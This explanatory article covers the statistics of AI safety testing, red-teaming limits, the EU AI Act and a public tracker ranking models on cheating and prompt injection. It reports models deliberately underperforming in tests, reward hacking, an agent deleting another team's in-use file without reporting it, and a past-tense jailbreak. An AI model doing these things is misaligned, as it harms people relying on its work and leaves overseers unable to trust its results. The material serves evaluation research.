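*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public site run by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives results from a November competition in which people tried to break models' safeguards. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. Even against the most resistant model, someone who tried 500 times would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰), if each attempt independently had a 0.3% chance of success.

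Safety testers therefore often use red-teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers and adapt to what the system does. Red-teaming is a good way to find failures, but a search that finds none is harder to interpret. The simplest case to analyze is one in which the tester draws attempts at random.

Suppose a tester sends a customer-service chatbot 300 requests for another customer's address, chosen independently from a large collection, and the chatbot refuses every time. The same calculation that gave a limit of 1.5% for a system with 200 straight successes gives the chatbot's highest plausible failure rate, p, at 95% confidence:

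p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The chatbot might never fail, but the test result is also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%. If the rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would have found at least one failure. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures per million requests at that rate |
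|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the tester would need about 470 trials in total, with no second failure.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester wrote 30 requests and sent each one ten times, and the chatbot always treats the same request the same way, the 300 trials contain only 30 separate pieces of evidence. The limit is then 9.5%.

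The limit also applies only to requests like those in the collection. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, cite research in which putting a harmful request in the past tense got around a model's safety training. If all 300 requests were in the present tense, the 1% limit would not cover a request for where the customer used to live. Adding more present-tense requests would lower the limit for that kind of request but provide no evidence about other kinds.

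Red-teamers don't draw their attempts at random, so this formula doesn't apply to their work. Their findings depend on who they are, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, especially if the team had little time or access. A useful report of an unsuccessful search therefore describes how the team searched and under what conditions.

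### Two jobs for evaluation in one law

The EU's AI Act calls for evaluating models both to classify them by capability and to find their risks. A general-purpose model's capability and the amount of computation used to train it help determine whether it belongs to a class that poses "systemic risk", which in the Act means a risk of large-scale harm. Developers must then evaluate models in this class to identify and reduce those risks, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

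Broad benchmarks work fairly well for the classification, because the Act defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Regulators can get much of what they need from a reliable ranking, and an error of a few points matters only for models near the boundary. These benchmarks are a poor way to find risks, because a model can rank well below the leaders and still give dangerous answers to particular questions.

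If a benchmark understates a model's capability and nothing else puts the model in the higher class, its developer is not required to look for systemic risks and may not do so. Evaluators who classify models should therefore worry about scores that are too low as well as scores that are too high.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a system performs in pre-release tests and how useful or risky it turns out to be in practice. More than 100 experts contributed to their report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit on AI safety. It came out in February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025, so its claims about what models can do are already dated. But the causes it gives for the gap have more to do with the tests than with any particular model.

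Many tests don't measure what they claim to. Some dangerous abilities are also hard to test safely, because a realistic test might involve having a model do part of the work of developing a weapon. Experiments have also shown that models can deliberately underperform in tests, so a low score on a dangerous ability doesn't always mean the model lacks it.

Another cause is that systems change between testing and use. In one study the report cites, researchers trained language models further to sound warmer. The warmer models made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. This is strong evidence that versions of a model with similar scores can have very different error rates. Buyers often adapt a model's manner to suit their customers and might assume that the published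 scores still apply.

A second study found unsafe or ambiguous replies among more than 300,000 real medical conversations with models that had done well on benchmarks. Without a failure rate, this is weaker evidence, because even very reliable models would give some bad replies in that many conversations. It does show that good benchmark results did not rule out such replies.

The third cause is that nobody can foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose system. But a hospital has only a few uses in mind, so it can record its own doctors, with their permission, and test the software on those recordings.

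The hospital can also test the software together with the people who work with it. Suppose the software gets a dose wrong in one note out of 1,000 and a pharmacist catches 95% of wrong doses. One note in 20,000 would then lead to a wrong prescription. But pharmacists who see hundreds of correct notes in a row may start to check less carefully, a tendency known as automation bias. If they catch only 50%, the figure rises to one in 2,000, even though the software hasn't changed. A pilot might reveal this drop in the catch rate, which no public benchmark of the software could measure.

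Engineers in some other industries present such evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. A public score would be one piece of evidence in the hospital's safety case, along with the recordings, the pharmacists' checks and the pilot results. Researchers have proposed safety cases for advanced AI too, but Bengio and colleagues report that nobody can yet give the kind of numerical guarantees about AI systems that some safety-critical industries require. Koyejo says that medical devices and aviation already have certificates, but general-purpose AI has nothing comparable.

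Developers have had to make release decisions anyway. In 2025 several companies tested their new models, could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. This is a reasonable way to use an inconclusive test, because it adds precautions without waiting for proof of danger. But the companies decided for themselves that the remaining risk was acceptable, and nobody else had an established way to check that judgement before release.

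Releasing a system in stages can limit the damage if the developer was wrong to trust it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can start with a few customers, watch what happens and withdraw the model if necessary. It can't withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it, so the decision to release one has to rely more on tests done beforehand.

### A public ranking of cheating

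Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, where a system exploits a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

The benchmark tests 20 models in 25 scenarios, and each model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. The scores range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report.

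| Model or group | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

This test looks for limitations but reports its results like a progress test, and it works reasonably well as both. The individual runs show engineers what their agents did wrong, and the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be luck. The order near the top is less certain. Faisal gives a margin of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so a small change in its result could move it ahead of or behind several neighbours.

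A low score doesn't show that a model can be trusted, either. Repeated runs of one scenario may all go the same way, so a test with 25 scenarios could amount to only 25 independent trials. By the same formula as before, a model that never cheated in that test might still cheat in up to about 11% of similar scenarios. A company that uses Astra also can't expect it to cheat in 0.8% of the company's own tasks. Gray Swan describes its test tasks as ordinary, but the company's tasks may offer more tempting shortcuts, or hardly any.

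The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's models rank in the middle or at the bottom for cheating, but Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best against prompt injection. Attackers succeeded 2.3% and 2.5% of the time against them, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures come from a test with 15 attacks and seem to give the chance that at least one of them works. If so, and if the attacks were independent and equally strong, each would succeed against Nemotron about 17% of the time. A company whose agent reads email from strangers should care more about the prompt injection ranking than the cheating ranking.

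Eastmoney reports that the tracker is meant to help companies judge the risk of deploying different models, and that most public safety data currently comes from the developers themselves. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private and pays for the public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest. However, it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. These ties are a reason for other groups to repeat the tests, though they don't show that the results are biased. Nvidia's poor result suggests that working with Gray Swan doesn't guarantee a good score.

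A company choosing an agent to manage its shared storage could reasonably use the tracker to rule out Gemini 3.8 Flash. It could then give each remaining model a copy of its own storage, including a few files that look unused but aren't, and see which of those files the model deletes. Whichever model it picks, it can require a person to approve every deletion until it has seen enough requests to know how often that person rejects them.
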